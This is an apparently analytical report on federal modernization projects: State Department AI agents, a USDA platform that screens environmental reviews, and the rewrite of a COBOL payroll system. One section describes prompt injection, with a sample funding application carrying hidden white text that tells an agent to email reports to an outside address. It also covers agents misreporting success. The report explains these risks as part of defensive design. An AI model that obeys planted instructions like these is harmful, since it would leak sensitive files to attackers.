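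The department may find it hard to give agents narrow permissions. Another State project was meant to bring identity and access together in one place, because the department managed users separately in each system and this had led to "disjointed" efforts, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing capacity to safeguard identity data*. If that work is incomplete, the department will have to set an agent's permissions system by system, and some older systems may offer only broad ones. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", according to Will (2026) in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

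A careful agent reopens the record to confirm that the system saved the right dates. An agent that skips this step may report success when the system rejected the form, or file the same request twice because the first attempt seemed to time out.

**Reporting or handing over.** The agent tells the employee what it did, or passes the case to a person if something is unclear. The department has also promised that a person will review every automated decision, ideally before the form is submitted. The agent needs to hand over enough cases that employees don't discover mistakes themselves, perhaps at the airport, but few enough that it still saves time.

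#### Longer tasks and permanent mistakes

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. Ritualo has in mind a much longer task, a diplomat's move to a new post, which involves family, schools, pets and "dozens of systems". With 36 steps, the same error rate would reduce the success rate to about 70%. If the agent caught and corrected four out of five of its errors, about 93% of moves would go through correctly, leaving about one family in 14 with a problem. Some people handling moves by hand make mistakes too.

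The harm also depends on whether someone can reverse the mistake. Nobody can recall an email from a foreign ministry's inbox the way an employee can withdraw a leave slip. A department can reduce this risk by letting agents carry out only reversible actions and prepare the rest for a person to complete, such as drafting an email for a person to send. This will reduce the promised time savings, but much less than having a person redo the whole task would.

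#### Instructions hidden in documents

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a security weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. A language model receives the user's request, the department's rules and any document it opens as text, and it cannot always distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a document and hope that the model follows it.

For example, someone might send an embassy a funding application with a hidden command for AI systems, written in white type on a white background, to email recent reports to an outside address. A chatbot that can only answer questions might produce a strange summary, but an agent with access to the reports and to email might send them. Training models to ignore such commands helps, but it doesn't work every time, and attackers can keep trying.

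The State Department is more exposed than most agencies because its embassies constantly receive documents from strangers and foreign intelligence services have good reason to attack it. The most dependable protection is to limit what any one agent can do. An agent that reads outsiders' documents should not also be able to open sensitive files and send messages. This limit conflicts with the project's purpose, which is to connect systems that are now separate, and somewhat with Fletcher's wish, reported in September 2025, to put all the department's administrative functions behind one chatbot. The department could still offer employees a single chatbot if that chatbot passed each request to a separate agent with narrow permissions.

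### Agents that employees build themselves

State has been moving toward letting its staff build AI tools for some time. MeriTalk reported that in its September 2025 strategy, the department promised employees "low-code" tools, which let people who aren't programmers assemble software. In January 2026 an official said that StateChat had just gained custom GPTs, which are chatbots that employees set up for particular jobs by giving them instructions and documents. The department's AI platform has also supported more than 120 projects by in-house builders, some of them for managing crises.

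It makes sense for employees to build their own tools because they know which parts of their work are tedious, and a central team could never get around to every visa section's spreadsheets. In the fall of 2025, ten teams of diplomats built ten usable tools in a six-hour hackathon without any developers, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The tools included chatbots for practicing negotiations and an interactive briefing guide for officers going to a new post.

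But those examples mostly give information. An agent that acts in other systems can do more damage, and there could soon be many of them. When the Pentagon gave its staff a Google tool for building agents, its chief AI officer expected a handful. Users made more than 40,000 in the first week and have since made over half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored. The count doesn't show how many of those agents are used. If State's 80,000 employees built agents at the same rate as the Pentagon's roughly three million military and civilian personnel, they would make about 13,000.

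The department put StateChat through cybersecurity, accessibility and performance checks and an independent evaluation. No central office can test 13,000 agents that thoroughly, so the department would have to rely on limits built into the platform. For instance, it could let anyone build an agent that reads public rules, but require approval for one that changes records or that other people will use.

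If a consular officer builds an agent that runs with the officer's access and then shares it with the whole embassy, colleagues may be able to use it to see files that they couldn't open themselves. An agent should therefore run with the permissions of the person using it. The department would have to enforce this rule in every system that agents can reach.

State may also struggle to maintain its agents, because diplomats change posts every two or three years. After its builder leaves, an agent may keep working until a form or a rule changes and nobody knows how to fix it. Custom GPTs already needed this kind of maintenance in March 2026, when employees had to move those that ran on Claude to another approved model by 6 March, only a week after the president's directive. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so each tool needs testing again. That is a nuisance for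 a chatbot that summarizes news, but it could be a serious problem for thousands of agents that file forms.

The department seems aware of some of this. When the custom GPTs launched, the official in charge of AI training said the department still needed "rules of the road". It now teaches them to new foreign service officers. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page promoting a webcast with a technology vendor, says the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years. Most of them will have learned to question an AI's answers, but building an agent that acts on other people's records takes further training.

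### From plans to agents in use

When Fletcher gave the leave-slip example in September 2025, the department was still "building to" it. The strategy it published that month went further, listing crisis response and foreign aid oversight as possible work for agents. By February 2026 Fletcher was saying, "We're going to roll out agentic AI", although the department's 2025 inventory of its AI uses listed no tool explicitly as an agent, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*.

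Fletcher said the plan was to "slap AI agents on top of older systems to buy us some time" while the department replaced the most expensive and fragile ones. This makes sense if the replacements follow, but an agent that makes an old system bearable also makes it easier to postpone replacing it. When a replacement arrives, someone will have to rebuild the agent to work with it.

On 14 April 2026, Ritualo said that the department was still "at an exploration stage" with agents and was discussing safeguards. Employees would have to understand that they are responsible for the results of what their agents do, and the department would need to be able to monitor which decisions an agent makes and why. The project began about three months later, and its first months could still be spent exploring. But the fund requires savings estimates before it pays, so the department must have made its estimate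 of 100,000 hours while it was still deciding where agents would be useful, and without much experience to base it on.

The department seems to have made only one pilot result public, and it concerns cybersecurity. Ray Romano, a senior official in its cyber threat unit, said in May that an agent could analyze the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, compared with four days for a person. FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers* (2026) described this as more than 75 times faster, which is right if a day means eight working hours. The agent ran in a closed test environment, and Romano's team compared its findings with analyses people had already completed.

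Romano said the team wanted to know how much time the agent saved and its error rate, but gave a figure only for the time. The 25-minute figure means little without the error rate. An agent that misses one malicious program in ten may be worse than no agent, because analysts might stop checking for themselves. Still, the method is good, and the help desk could copy it by running an agent on old requests and comparing its actions with what staff did.

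The department's own tests would be more useful than general benchmarks, because even a very capable agent may struggle with an old leave system that has unusual forms and poor documentation. Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, GAO cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30% of software development tasks on its own, but agents have improved so much since then that this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

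The department's July playbook includes plans for systems in which several specialized agents work together on complex tasks (MeriTalk, 2026). It sets aside four to six months for adding advanced features, including agents, to an existing tool, so a project begun in July 2026 might have its first agents between November and January. If the department instead takes agents through the same stages as StateChat, with four to six months of early testing, another four to six months of wider testing and a launch of about a month, employees would not get them until at least April 2027. The slower route would be better for agents that can change records, even if it delays the $15 million in savings.

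The playbook also advises agencies to measure the effect of their tools with surveys and focus groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). State could get better evidence for the help desk, because help desks generally record when each request arrives, when staff close it and whether the employee returns with the same problem. If the department compares those records from before and after it introduces the agents, and counts the time staff spend checking the agents' work, it will have a much firmer figure than it has for StateChat.

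## The Agriculture Department's $10 million platform for environmental reviews

The fund expects the Agriculture Department's platform for environmental reviews to save 1.8 million hours of work a year. That is 18 times the savings it expects from the State Department's agents, for a little over half the money. The platform will merge the department's ten review systems, and its AI will pick out the applications that qualify for the fastest kind of review. A mistaken approval could be much harder to undo than a wrong leave slip, since a wetland that a farmer drains as a result may take decades to recover.

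### The three routes under NEPA

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to assess environmental effects before they act. A farmer who clears land with private money generally doesn't need a NEPA review, but one who asks the Agriculture Department for a loan or grant to do it may need one, because the department would be helping to pay for the work. The department's regulations, in eCFR's *National Environment Policy Act* (2026), call the law "purely procedural", so an agency that finds serious harm can still approve the project as long as it has considered the harm first.

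There are three routes through a review:

| Route | When an agency uses it | Length of the document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The project is of a type that normally has no significant effects | A short signed finding, or nothing | None in the law |
| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely, or nobody knows | Up to 75 pages | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | Significant effects are likely | Up to 150 pages, or 300 for very complex projects | 2 years |

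Congress set these page limits and deadlines in 2023. The page limits exclude citations and appendices. Many older impact statements are far longer. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on nine of them, the longest of which had nearly 900 pages.

The same kind of farm work can follow any of the three routes. The department's list of exclusions covers clearing up to 15 acres. Clearing 60 acres exceeds that limit, so the department would have to write an assessment unless another exclusion covered the work. If the clearing were likely to destroy an important wetland, it would need a full impact statement.

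Under the department's rule, officials must first look for one of the department's own exclusions, then for one they could adopt from another agency, and then consider whether to create or revise one. They move on to an assessment or an impact statement only if none of these steps works. Once one of the department's agencies has adopted an exclusion from outside the department, all the others can use it too.

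Mondaq's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* counts 48 exclusions that require a written record, such as digging a pond, and 39 that don't, such as putting up a fence.

### Extraordinary circumstances

An exclusion covers a type of project, but a particular project can be riskier than others of its type. Clearing 12 acres is usually harmless, but not if an endangered bird breeds there. The rule calls such exceptions "extraordinary circumstances", and they can disqualify a project from the quickest form of review. The rule suggests what officials might look for, including protected species, floodplains, wetlands, a town's water supply, important farmland, historic buildings and Native American religious sites.

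One of these things counts as an extraordinary circumstance only if the project's effect on it would be significant, or if there is reasonable uncertainty about whether it would be. A wetland at the far end of the farm doesn't count if the work can't affect it. A project with a significant effect needs an impact statement, and one whose effect is uncertain needs an assessment. The official can also change the project, for example by keeping bulldozers away from a stream, and then use the exclusion.

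The rule gives the responsible official "sole discretion" over which of these resources to consider, though specialists from several fields are supposed to inform the choice. According to Mondaq, this discretion is new and brings flexibility and possible legal weaknesses. It is also awkward for software, because two officials may lawfully check the same project for different things, but a program needs one list. Someone at the department will have to decide what the platform always checks, which could well make reviews more consistent than they are now.

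### The policy behind the project

The platform is part of a wider attempt by the Trump administration to speed up permits with better software. In April 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum on permitting technology. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, set up a Permitting Innovation Center on 30 April, according to the *Permitting Technology Action Plan* that CEQ issued in May. The White House's *Trump Administration Launches Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025) presented the plan as a way for agencies to exchange information easily and for applicants to see when to expect a decision.

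The plan lists ten capabilities that every agency's permitting software should have. CEQ's *Minimum Functional Requirements and Implementation Paths* tells agencies to plan how they will reach the highest level in each, or explain why a capability doesn't apply to them. It also encourages them to build tools together and share code. The fund's July call asked applicants to advance these agency plans.

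It was unclear at first who would pay for all this, as Government Executive (2025) pointed out. Part of the answer came on 12 June 2026 from the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates reviews of large infrastructure projects. The Permitting Council (2026) announced over $14 million for three projects:

- The Army Corps of Engineers gets $7.1 million to replace five separate systems with one that uses AI to take over routine data work.
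- The Coast Guard gets $4.8 million for an online system for bridge permits.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which pays for broadband networks, gets $2.8 million for an AI tool that drafts environmental assessments. It expects to save three to six weeks per assessment, or about 15% to 20%.

The Corps project is the closest to the Agriculture Department's. It combines half as many systems for a little less money.

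#### One rule in place of seven

The department consolidated its NEPA regulations before it began consolidating its software. Until July 2025, seven of its agencies, including the Forest Service, the Farm Service Agency and Rural Development, had their own regulations. All seven sets supplemented CEQ's regulations, which CEQ repealed in April 2025. The department replaced the seven sets with one on 3 July 2025, through an interim rule that took effect immediately, and made the rule final with minor changes on 3 April 2026.

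The preamble to the Agriculture Department's final rule, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), gives two further reasons for the change. Congress amended NEPA in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Court told judges to show "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions in environmental reviews, and complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits had been writing longer and longer impact statements.

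The platform is much easier to build now that the department has a single rule. Under the old arrangement, the software would have needed seven sets of categories and procedures, and a change to any of them could have broken it. The new rule also requires the department to centralize its NEPA databases and information technology, so the department is meeting its own requirement by building the platform.

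### How an application might go through the platform

The fund describes the platform only briefly, but the rule shows what the platform will have to do. A farmer might ask the department for help clearing 12 acres of scrub and digging a pond for cattle.

The farmer fills in an online form and draws the site on a map. Software can check that the form is complete and calculate the area without AI. Emily Domenech, the Permitting Council's executive director, similarly said that some of the automation in the projects her agency is funding was "not that complicated" and that the government was "just really behind" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*, 2026).

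The next step is to find the right exclusion. The 15-acre limit is a fixed rule, and 12 acres is below it. If the farmer also plans to harvest trees, an approved forestry plan has to cover the harvest. The pond needs a written record. Matching the farmer's own words to the department's categories is harder. Installing a water tank on already disturbed ground needs no record, but in Texas a "tank" is often a pond. A language model can usually tell from the rest of the application which one the farmer means, but a keyword search would get it wrong.

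Some of the categories are confusing. Loans for added farm storage are on the list that needs no record, but the construction of a new farm storage facility is on the list that does, so a loan to build a grain bin seems to fit both. Unless the department decides such cases in advance, the AI's classification will be a guess and may differ from one application to the next.

The platform can then compare the site with maps of floodplains, wetlands, protected habitat and historic places. These maps are incomplete because a survey may have missed a small wetland, nobody has found every archaeological site, and some tribes prefer to keep the locations of sacred places confidential. An overlap is a good reason to involve a specialist, but a site with no overlaps may still contain something the maps don't show.

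If the map shows a wetland a few hundred yards downstream, someone has to judge whether the pond would hold back enough water to damage it. That depends on rainfall, the soil, the size of the pond and who else uses the stream. AI can help by collecting the soil survey and finding earlier reviews of similar ponds. The rule allows officials to rely on those reviews if the work and the surroundings are "substantially the same", though someone still has to decide whether two ponds are similar enough. Searching for precedents is one of the better uses for the platform, because the department's past reviews are now spread over ten systems.

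Finally, an official signs and dates a finding that names the exclusion, lists the resources considered and states that there are no extraordinary circumstances. The farmer can usually start digging as soon as the official signs. If the farmer had asked only to clear the 12 acres, the department would not have had to write a finding, and there would be little record of a mistake unless the platform kept its own log of what it checked.

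### What the fund promises

Will reported that the fund expects the platform to process about 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time", compared with the weeks or months these reviews used to take. The share of all applications processed this quickly would depend on how many are on the fast track. For example, if 6,000 of 10,000 applications were on the fast track, the platform would process about 4,700 almost at once, or 47% of the total, and the other 5,300 would still have to wait for staff.

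Near-instant processing is most plausible for the exclusions that need no written record. For the others, the software could draft the finding in seconds, but an official still has to sign it, and it is supposed to reflect specialists' input. Either the official signs with little time to think, which is a problem for any project that relies on human review, or "processed" means only that the paperwork is ready.

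The promise of 1.8 million hours, equal to the work of about 900 full-time employees, is harder to believe. The Army Corps expects its own $7.1 million system to save more than 42,000 hours a year, or the work of 21 employees, Domenech told Bloomberg Government. The Agriculture Department is promising to save about 30 times as many hours per dollar.

The difference could be real if the department handles a very large number of small applications. Saving 1.8 million hours a year would take 180,000 applications at ten hours saved on each, or 900,000 at two hours. The United States has about 1.9 million farms, so the first figure is possible, but the second would require nearly one application for every two farms each year. The platform must therefore save at least several hours per application, which is a lot for reviews that are supposed to be the simplest.

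The two promises also concern different kinds of time. An application may wait in a queue for three weeks and then take an hour to review. Processing it instantly would spare the applicant three weeks of waiting but save the department only an hour of work. So even if the platform meets the 78% target, it could save far less staff time than the fund expects.

### Precision and recall

The AI's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether it is safe. Recall and precision are more useful. If the AI's job is to find applications that need closer study, *recall* is the share of those applications that it finds, and low recall means it misses harms. *Precision* is the share of the applications it flags that need closer study, and low precision means staff waste time.

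Here is a hypothetical example. Of 1,000 applications, 100 need closer study. The AI has a recall of 95%, so it finds 95 of them and misses five. It also flags 95 harmless applications by mistake:

| | Flagged for staff | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs closer study | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 95 | 805 | 900 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 190, or 50%. Half of the applications staff look at are harmless, which is a reasonable tradeoff for finding most of the problems. The five missed applications, 5% of those with problems, go through without anyone studying them. At the same rates, a system handling 180,000 applications a year would wrongly clear 900.

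The AI in this example gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 applications, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that cleared every application would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 100 problems.

The department could make the same AI sound much better by reporting the share of cleared applications that were harmless. The fund describes the AI's task as finding applications that are *eligible* for the fast route. Of the 810 applications that the AI cleared, 805 were harmless, which gives a precision of 99.4%. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show that one dangerous application in 20 got through. To interpret a performance figure for the platform, readers need to know which group of applications it refers to.

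The department can raise recall by setting the AI to flag anything doubtful, but this gives staff more to read and conflicts with the 78% target. If the platform has to process 780 of every 1,000 fast-track applications by itself, it can pass at most 220 to staff. That is enough in the example, where only 100 need study. In a region full of wetlands, where perhaps 300 of every 1,000 need it, the platform could meet the target only by clearing at least 80 that it shouldn't. The 78% figure would therefore be better used as a forecast than as a goal.

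### How AI has done on environmental reviews

Most published tests measure how well AI reads or writes impact statements, the longest documents that NEPA requires. They are only partly relevant to the platform, which will mostly handle the shortest ones.

Meyur and colleagues, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department laboratory, tested how well AI models answer questions about environmental impact statements. NEPA experts picked ten passages from each of nine statements, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote questions and answers based on them. After removing the faulty ones, the researchers had 1,590 questions, about half of them closed questions with short answers. Five models then answered the questions, using the whole document in some runs, passages found by a search in others, and the exact passage containing the answer in others.

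All five models did best when given the exact passage. They also did much better with search results than with the whole document, which suggests that they had trouble using long texts. However, experts checked only a sample of 100 questions, and GPT-4, one of the models tested, had written the test. The models are also well out of date, and current ones handle long documents much better. But even a very good model can't use a document stored in a system it can't search. At a workshop that PNNL reported on, people who work on permits named separate databases and inconsistent data standards as major barriers to using AI. The platform could remove both barriers within the department, even if its AI is mediocre.

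*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, is a newer test that deals with writing. It gave AI agents 102 tasks taken from published impact statements, including five led by the Agriculture Department and five by the Forest Service. For each task, an agent had to read roughly six sources and draft a section, typically of around 1,300 words. Nineteen experts wrote the instructions and the marking schemes. The three agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than a simpler setup in which the same models received passages from a search.

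The same three models also scored the drafts from 1 to 5. This is questionable because models may give higher scores to writing like their own, but the researchers checked the scores against those of human experts.

OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test, reported that agents could save between one and five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. That is useful, but drafting would still be far from near real time. OpenAI also sells such agents, and the test used tasks with clear instructions and the right sources already gathered. Newer models would probably save more time, but Acharya said in PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) that the systems "still require human oversight".

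When OpenAI looked into the failures in this test, it traced some of them to outdated sources or poor marking criteria. It warned that models may not point out old, incomplete or contradictory sources unless told to. If the platform's wetland map is 30 years old, the AI may apply it perfectly and still clear a project that it should have flagged, and a better model wouldn't necessarily help.

AI can also sort public comments on larger projects. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes work on this and warns that an agency could face lawsuits or lose the public's trust if software misreads or ignores comments. In that work, AI therefore only processes text, in a way that experts can audit, and people make the decisions. Categorical exclusions usually don't involve public comments, so neighbors who know about a spring or an old burial ground may never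 get the chance to mention it.

None of these tests measures recall for extraordinary circumstances, which is the number the department most needs. Before the platform goes live, the department could measure it fairly cheaply by running the AI on a few thousand old applications, including some that officials took off the fast route. State's cyber team tested its agent in much the same way. Experts would need to recheck a sample, since past officials made mistakes too. PNNL has collected more than 140,000 NEPA documents from over 50 years, which other agencies could use in the same way.

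### Speed, missed harms and lawsuits

The case for speed is strong for most fast-track projects. They qualify because their type normally does no significant harm, so a two-month wait for a predictable approval helps neither the farmer nor the environment, and the farmer may miss a planting season. Many supporters of the new rule told the department about decades of frustration with getting infrastructure, energy and timber projects through reviews. In a press release by USDA (2026), the department's deputy secretary, Stephen Vaden, called NEPA the "greatest roadblock" to protecting forests from wildfires.

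Automation may also prevent errors. Domenech said copying and pasting by hand was introducing mistakes into bridge permits. She wants AI to take over such chores so that employees have time for the hard reviews, or for checking the AI's work.

That depends on having the employees. Ryan Hathaway, a former CEQ official, told Nextgov/FCW in 2025 that only a "scarce few" people with the necessary experience were left in the government. Hathaway had not seen a larger loss of NEPA staff in a federal career. If the department uses the platform to manage with fewer specialists, the hard reviews will get no more attention than before, and the department will have lost the people best able to notice the AI's mistakes.

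Many critics object to the new rules more than to the software. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and its allies complained that the repeal of CEQ's regulations had left rules that differ from agency to agency. Heller (2026), in *USDA advances fast-track rules for logging, forest thinning*, reported that the department's rule will shorten public comment periods in some cases. The department received about 6,075 submissions on the rule, about 5,020 of them identical form letters. In the other submissions, opponents said that the rule would not lead to a full evaluation of environmental effects, and many described how their comments had improved past decisions.

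The software could make these problems worse. Xuereb (2026) argues in *The Price of Speed* that the recent cutbacks to NEPA redistribute risk, and fast approvals are a good example. The farmer with the pond benefits from a quick answer, while the neighbors downstream bear most of the risk that it is wrong.

A talk published by the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) offers a sensible test for each part of the platform. It advises practitioners to use AI only if they can explain how it produced its output, check the sources independently and defend the result in a public record. The map comparison passes easily. A language model's conclusion that a pond won't harm a wetland passes only if the official can see what it is based on and would have reached the same conclusion. The talk lists "automating conclusions" among the bad uses of AI, and clearing applications without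 human review comes close to that.

Lawsuits are probably a smaller danger than some critics and lawyers suggest. Opponents of a project can ask a court to find that an agency's review was "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Congressional Research Service. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, asks whether impact statements written by AI would survive such a challenge. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, expects opponents to exploit an agency's use of AI and advises businesses to make sure the agency documents that use well. Domenech doesn't expect more lawsuits, because employees still make the decisions.

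But these warnings apply mainly to the longer reviews. In its review of 2025 court decisions, NAEP counted 32 substantive NEPA cases. Only two concerned categorical exclusions, and the government won both. After *Seven County*, judges should be even more reluctant to overrule an agency.

This ought to reassure the department, but it makes the critics' other worry more serious. Hardly anyone will sue over a farm pond, so if the platform wrongly clears one, a court is unlikely to catch the mistake. There may be no public comments either, so the department will have to do almost all the checking itself.

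### Separating the software from the rule

The department was already reporting much faster reviews before the fund announced the platform. On 7 April 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said that since the previous July its agencies had shown they could cut review times "by up to 80%", saving millions of dollars. The 80% figure is the best result, not the average. USDA credits the faster reviews to the new rule.

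The fund compares the platform with the weeks or months that reviews "used to take". If that refers to the period before July 2025, the platform will get credit for time the rule had already saved. Suppose a typical review took 50 days under the old rules and takes ten under the new one. A platform that cuts it to one day saves nine days, but a comparison with the old rules would credit it with 49.

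The same problem affects the estimate of 1.8 million hours saved. If staff spent 3 million hours a year on these reviews before the rule changed, and the change cut that to 1.5 million, the platform could not save 1.8 million hours even if it did all the remaining work. The estimate makes sense only if the department still spends well over 1.8 million hours a year on the reviews.

A fair baseline would therefore start after the rule took effect and end before the platform goes live. For most of the department, that period is already more than a year long. But Rural Development, which lends money for rural housing, utilities and businesses, announced only on 12 May 2026 that its programs would follow the new rule "effective immediately" (USDA Rural Development, 2026), so its baseline should start on that date.

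The late switch also lets the department estimate what the rule did by itself. If reviews got faster at the Farm Service Agency in the second half of 2025 but not at Rural Development, the rule is a likely cause. The two agencies do different work, though, so the department should compare similar applications, such as loans for small buildings.

The department can use the same method for the platform if it moves its agencies over one at a time, as it probably will with ten systems to replace. Suppose reviews fall from ten days to two at the first agency to move, while at an agency still waiting they fall from ten to seven as staff get used to the new rule. The platform's effect is then about five days, because the first agency would probably have saved three of its eight days anyway. It would be even better to choose at random which applications go through the AI during the first few months,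 with staff reviewing the rest as usual.

The department will also have to watch for changes in the mix of applications. CEQ's chair, Katherine Scarlett, said in May that the administration was pursuing new technology and wider use of exclusions at the same time (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Pushes AI Tools To Speed Federal Permitting*, 2026). A project that once needed a year-long assessment and now qualifies for an exclusion will go through the platform in minutes, but most of the time saved will come from the exclusion, which the department could have granted without any software.

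## The $52.3 million replacement of a federal payroll system

The National Finance Center, a unit of the Agriculture Department in New Orleans, runs payroll for much of the federal government. It opened in 1973 to pay the department's own staff and took on its first outside payroll customer in 1984. It now serves more than 170 agencies, including the departments of Homeland Security and Justice. It was paying roughly 605,000 people every two weeks when it announced its TMF award on 20 October 2026, according to its *News Headlines*.

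In January 2025 the number was about 680,000, according to HigherGov (2025), a site that tracks government contracts. Cuts to the federal workforce probably explain most of the drop. The center normally gets no money from Congress and relies on customer fees. Since its software costs about the same to run for 605,000 people as for 680,000, the cost per person has risen.

The center has never missed a payroll. In 2017 a tornado tore apart its building, but it resumed critical work at a backup site within 12 hours and paid everyone on schedule, according to the National Finance Center's *NFC Overview*, a brochure for customers. That payroll came to almost $3 billion. The IT Dashboard's *Business Case*, a federal web page on the system's costs and performance, reported that 100% of salary payments were on time in July 2025.

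### Old code that few people understand

The center's programmers built the payroll system over several decades in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. The code is a bigger problem than the mainframe it runs on. In *Stabilizing and Modernizing the National Finance Center's Operations* (2023), the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise the government, found that the mainframe was under warranty and that vendors still supported its operating system. But the code had more than 20 subsystems, little documentation and a structure so tangled that people who worked with it called it "spaghetti code". In code like that, a change to overtime pay might also alter retirement deductions, and programmers have to test it to be sure. Some customers were still waiting for changes they had requested six or more years earlier.

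In April 2023, 18 of the 60 jobs in the group that maintains the mainframe programs were vacant. About 38% of the center's staff could already retire, and about 59% would be able to by 2028. Hiring is hard because few younger programmers know COBOL. A good programmer can learn the language in a few months, but learning this system's undocumented exceptions takes much longer.

The fund warns that a failure or cyberattack could stop paychecks and benefits for hundreds of thousands of federal employees. The center's record is spotless, and the fund has an obvious reason to stress the danger, which justifies its largest investment of the year. But the National Academy of Public Administration had reached much the same conclusion three years earlier. It also found that no other organization could readily take over the center's customers, because each customer has its own specialized procedures.

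The payroll system is probably less likely to stop completely than to fail partially. For example, Congress might change a tax rule from 1 January and the remaining programmers might not update the code in time, so that thousands of people have the wrong amount withheld. If the system did go down for a whole pay period, the center might be able to repeat everyone's previous payment and correct it later. That would work well for an office employee on a fixed salary but badly for a border agent whose overtime varies.

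### How to replace a payroll system

The team first has to write down the pay rules. The federal government has dozens of pay plans, which are sets of rules for particular groups of employees, and Congress keeps adding to them. Under one recent law, high earners aged 50 or over may make extra "catch-up" contributions to their retirement savings only from income they have already paid tax on. The National Finance Center's *NFC Secure Act 2.0 Mandatory ROTH Catch-up for High Earners* (2025) sets out what its software must do to apply this one rule. The center drafted the document in April 2025 and was on the third version by July 2026.

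The old code may also contain rules that aren't written down anywhere else. If the code doesn't match the law, someone has to find out whether the code is wrong or reflects a lawful exception that nobody documented.

Next, the team cleans and moves the data. An employee may have two records after changing agencies, or a leave balance that doesn't match the hours earned and used. A wrong start date can give someone too little vacation for years, because federal employees earn leave faster as they gain seniority. The new system needs some old data even to calculate current pay. For instance, the catch-up rule depends on what each person earned the year before.

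Then the old and new systems calculate the same payroll in parallel, but only the old one pays people. Suppose an employee earns $40 an hour and works ten eight-hour shifts, four of them from 4 p.m. to midnight. Under the main federal pay plan, the employee gets 10% extra for regular hours after 6 p.m., which comes to 24 hours:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay (80 hours at $40) | $3,200 | $3,200 |
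| Night pay ($4 an hour) | $96 for 24 hours | $128 for 32 hours |
| Total | $3,296 | $3,328 |

The new system paid night pay for all 32 hours of the evening shifts. It probably applied a rule from the pay plans for blue-collar employees, who generally get night pay for a whole shift if most of its hours qualify. The old system is right in this case, but sometimes the new one will be, and the center will then have to decide what to do about years of wrong paychecks.

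If the two systems disagreed on only 1% of paychecks, staff would have 6,050 differences to explain every two weeks. At half an hour each, that would keep 38 people busy full time. But many differences have the same cause, so correcting the night pay rule might clear several hundred at once. The team repeats the parallel run until only a few differences remain and it understands them.

Finally, agencies switch over in groups. The center's customers range from about 200 employees to more than 200,000, so it makes sense to begin with a small one. The start of a calendar year is a convenient time to switch because the running tax totals reset to zero. The old system has to keep running until the last agency leaves. The National Academy of Public Administration put the cost of running it at $20 million to $22 million a year, and most of that will probably remain after half the customers have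 moved. Large savings are therefore likely to come only at the end, and one big agency that isn't ready can delay them for everyone.

### What AI can do in a payroll system

The fund describes the platform as "built around" AI, but the AI's role is unclear, and there is no mention of a particular task for it in Will's report.

AI should not calculate the pay itself. The same hours at the same rate must always produce the same paycheck, and an employee who disputes a payment needs to see which rule produced it. Fixed rules in ordinary software make both possible. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, and even if it were right 99.9% of the time, it would pay 605 people wrongly every two weeks. Ordinary software makes mistakes too, but it repeats them, so an auditor can trace an error to a single rule and correct it for everyone.

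AI can help a great deal with building the software, though. A model can read a COBOL routine, explain in plain English which rule it applies, and draft a version in a modern language. Payroll suits this well because programmers can test the new version against millions of old paychecks. However, a perfect translation would also copy the old system's mistakes. If the department buys commercial software instead of rewriting its own, the plain-English explanations will still be valuable, but it won't need the translated code.

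AI is also useful for testing because it can come up with difficult cases, such as an employee who turns 50, moves to another agency and works nights, all in the same pay period. In 2023, the center's mainframe developers sometimes tested their own software, so almost any independent testing would be an improvement.

AI could also answer questions about pay. When the National Academy of Public Administration studied the center, agencies' staff could wait on hold for up to an hour and then reach someone who rarely knew the answer. A chatbot with access to the pay rules could explain why someone's take-home pay fell by $40. It should not be able to change the bank account where a salary is paid just because a caller asks, since thieves would try that.

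Before each payday, software can also flag paychecks that look wrong, such as one that is double the previous amount. A person can then check whether it is a lawful bonus or a typing error. Simply comparing each paycheck with the previous one will catch many of these cases. AI may be better at finding less obvious patterns, such as everyone in one office suddenly stopping state tax payments.

Plain automation may matter more than AI for the center's own staff. They were spending a lot of time redoing work and fixing errors because the payroll system did not route forms and approvals automatically, which software can do without AI.

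If AI does these jobs around a fixed pay calculation, the fund's phrase is fairly accurate. The project would be a bad idea if a model decided what people earn, but nothing suggests that the department is planning this.

### Whether $52.3 million is enough

The National Academy of Public Administration estimated in 2023 that moving the payroll system off its mainframe would cost at least $200 million to $300 million. The TMF award is between a sixth and a quarter of that.

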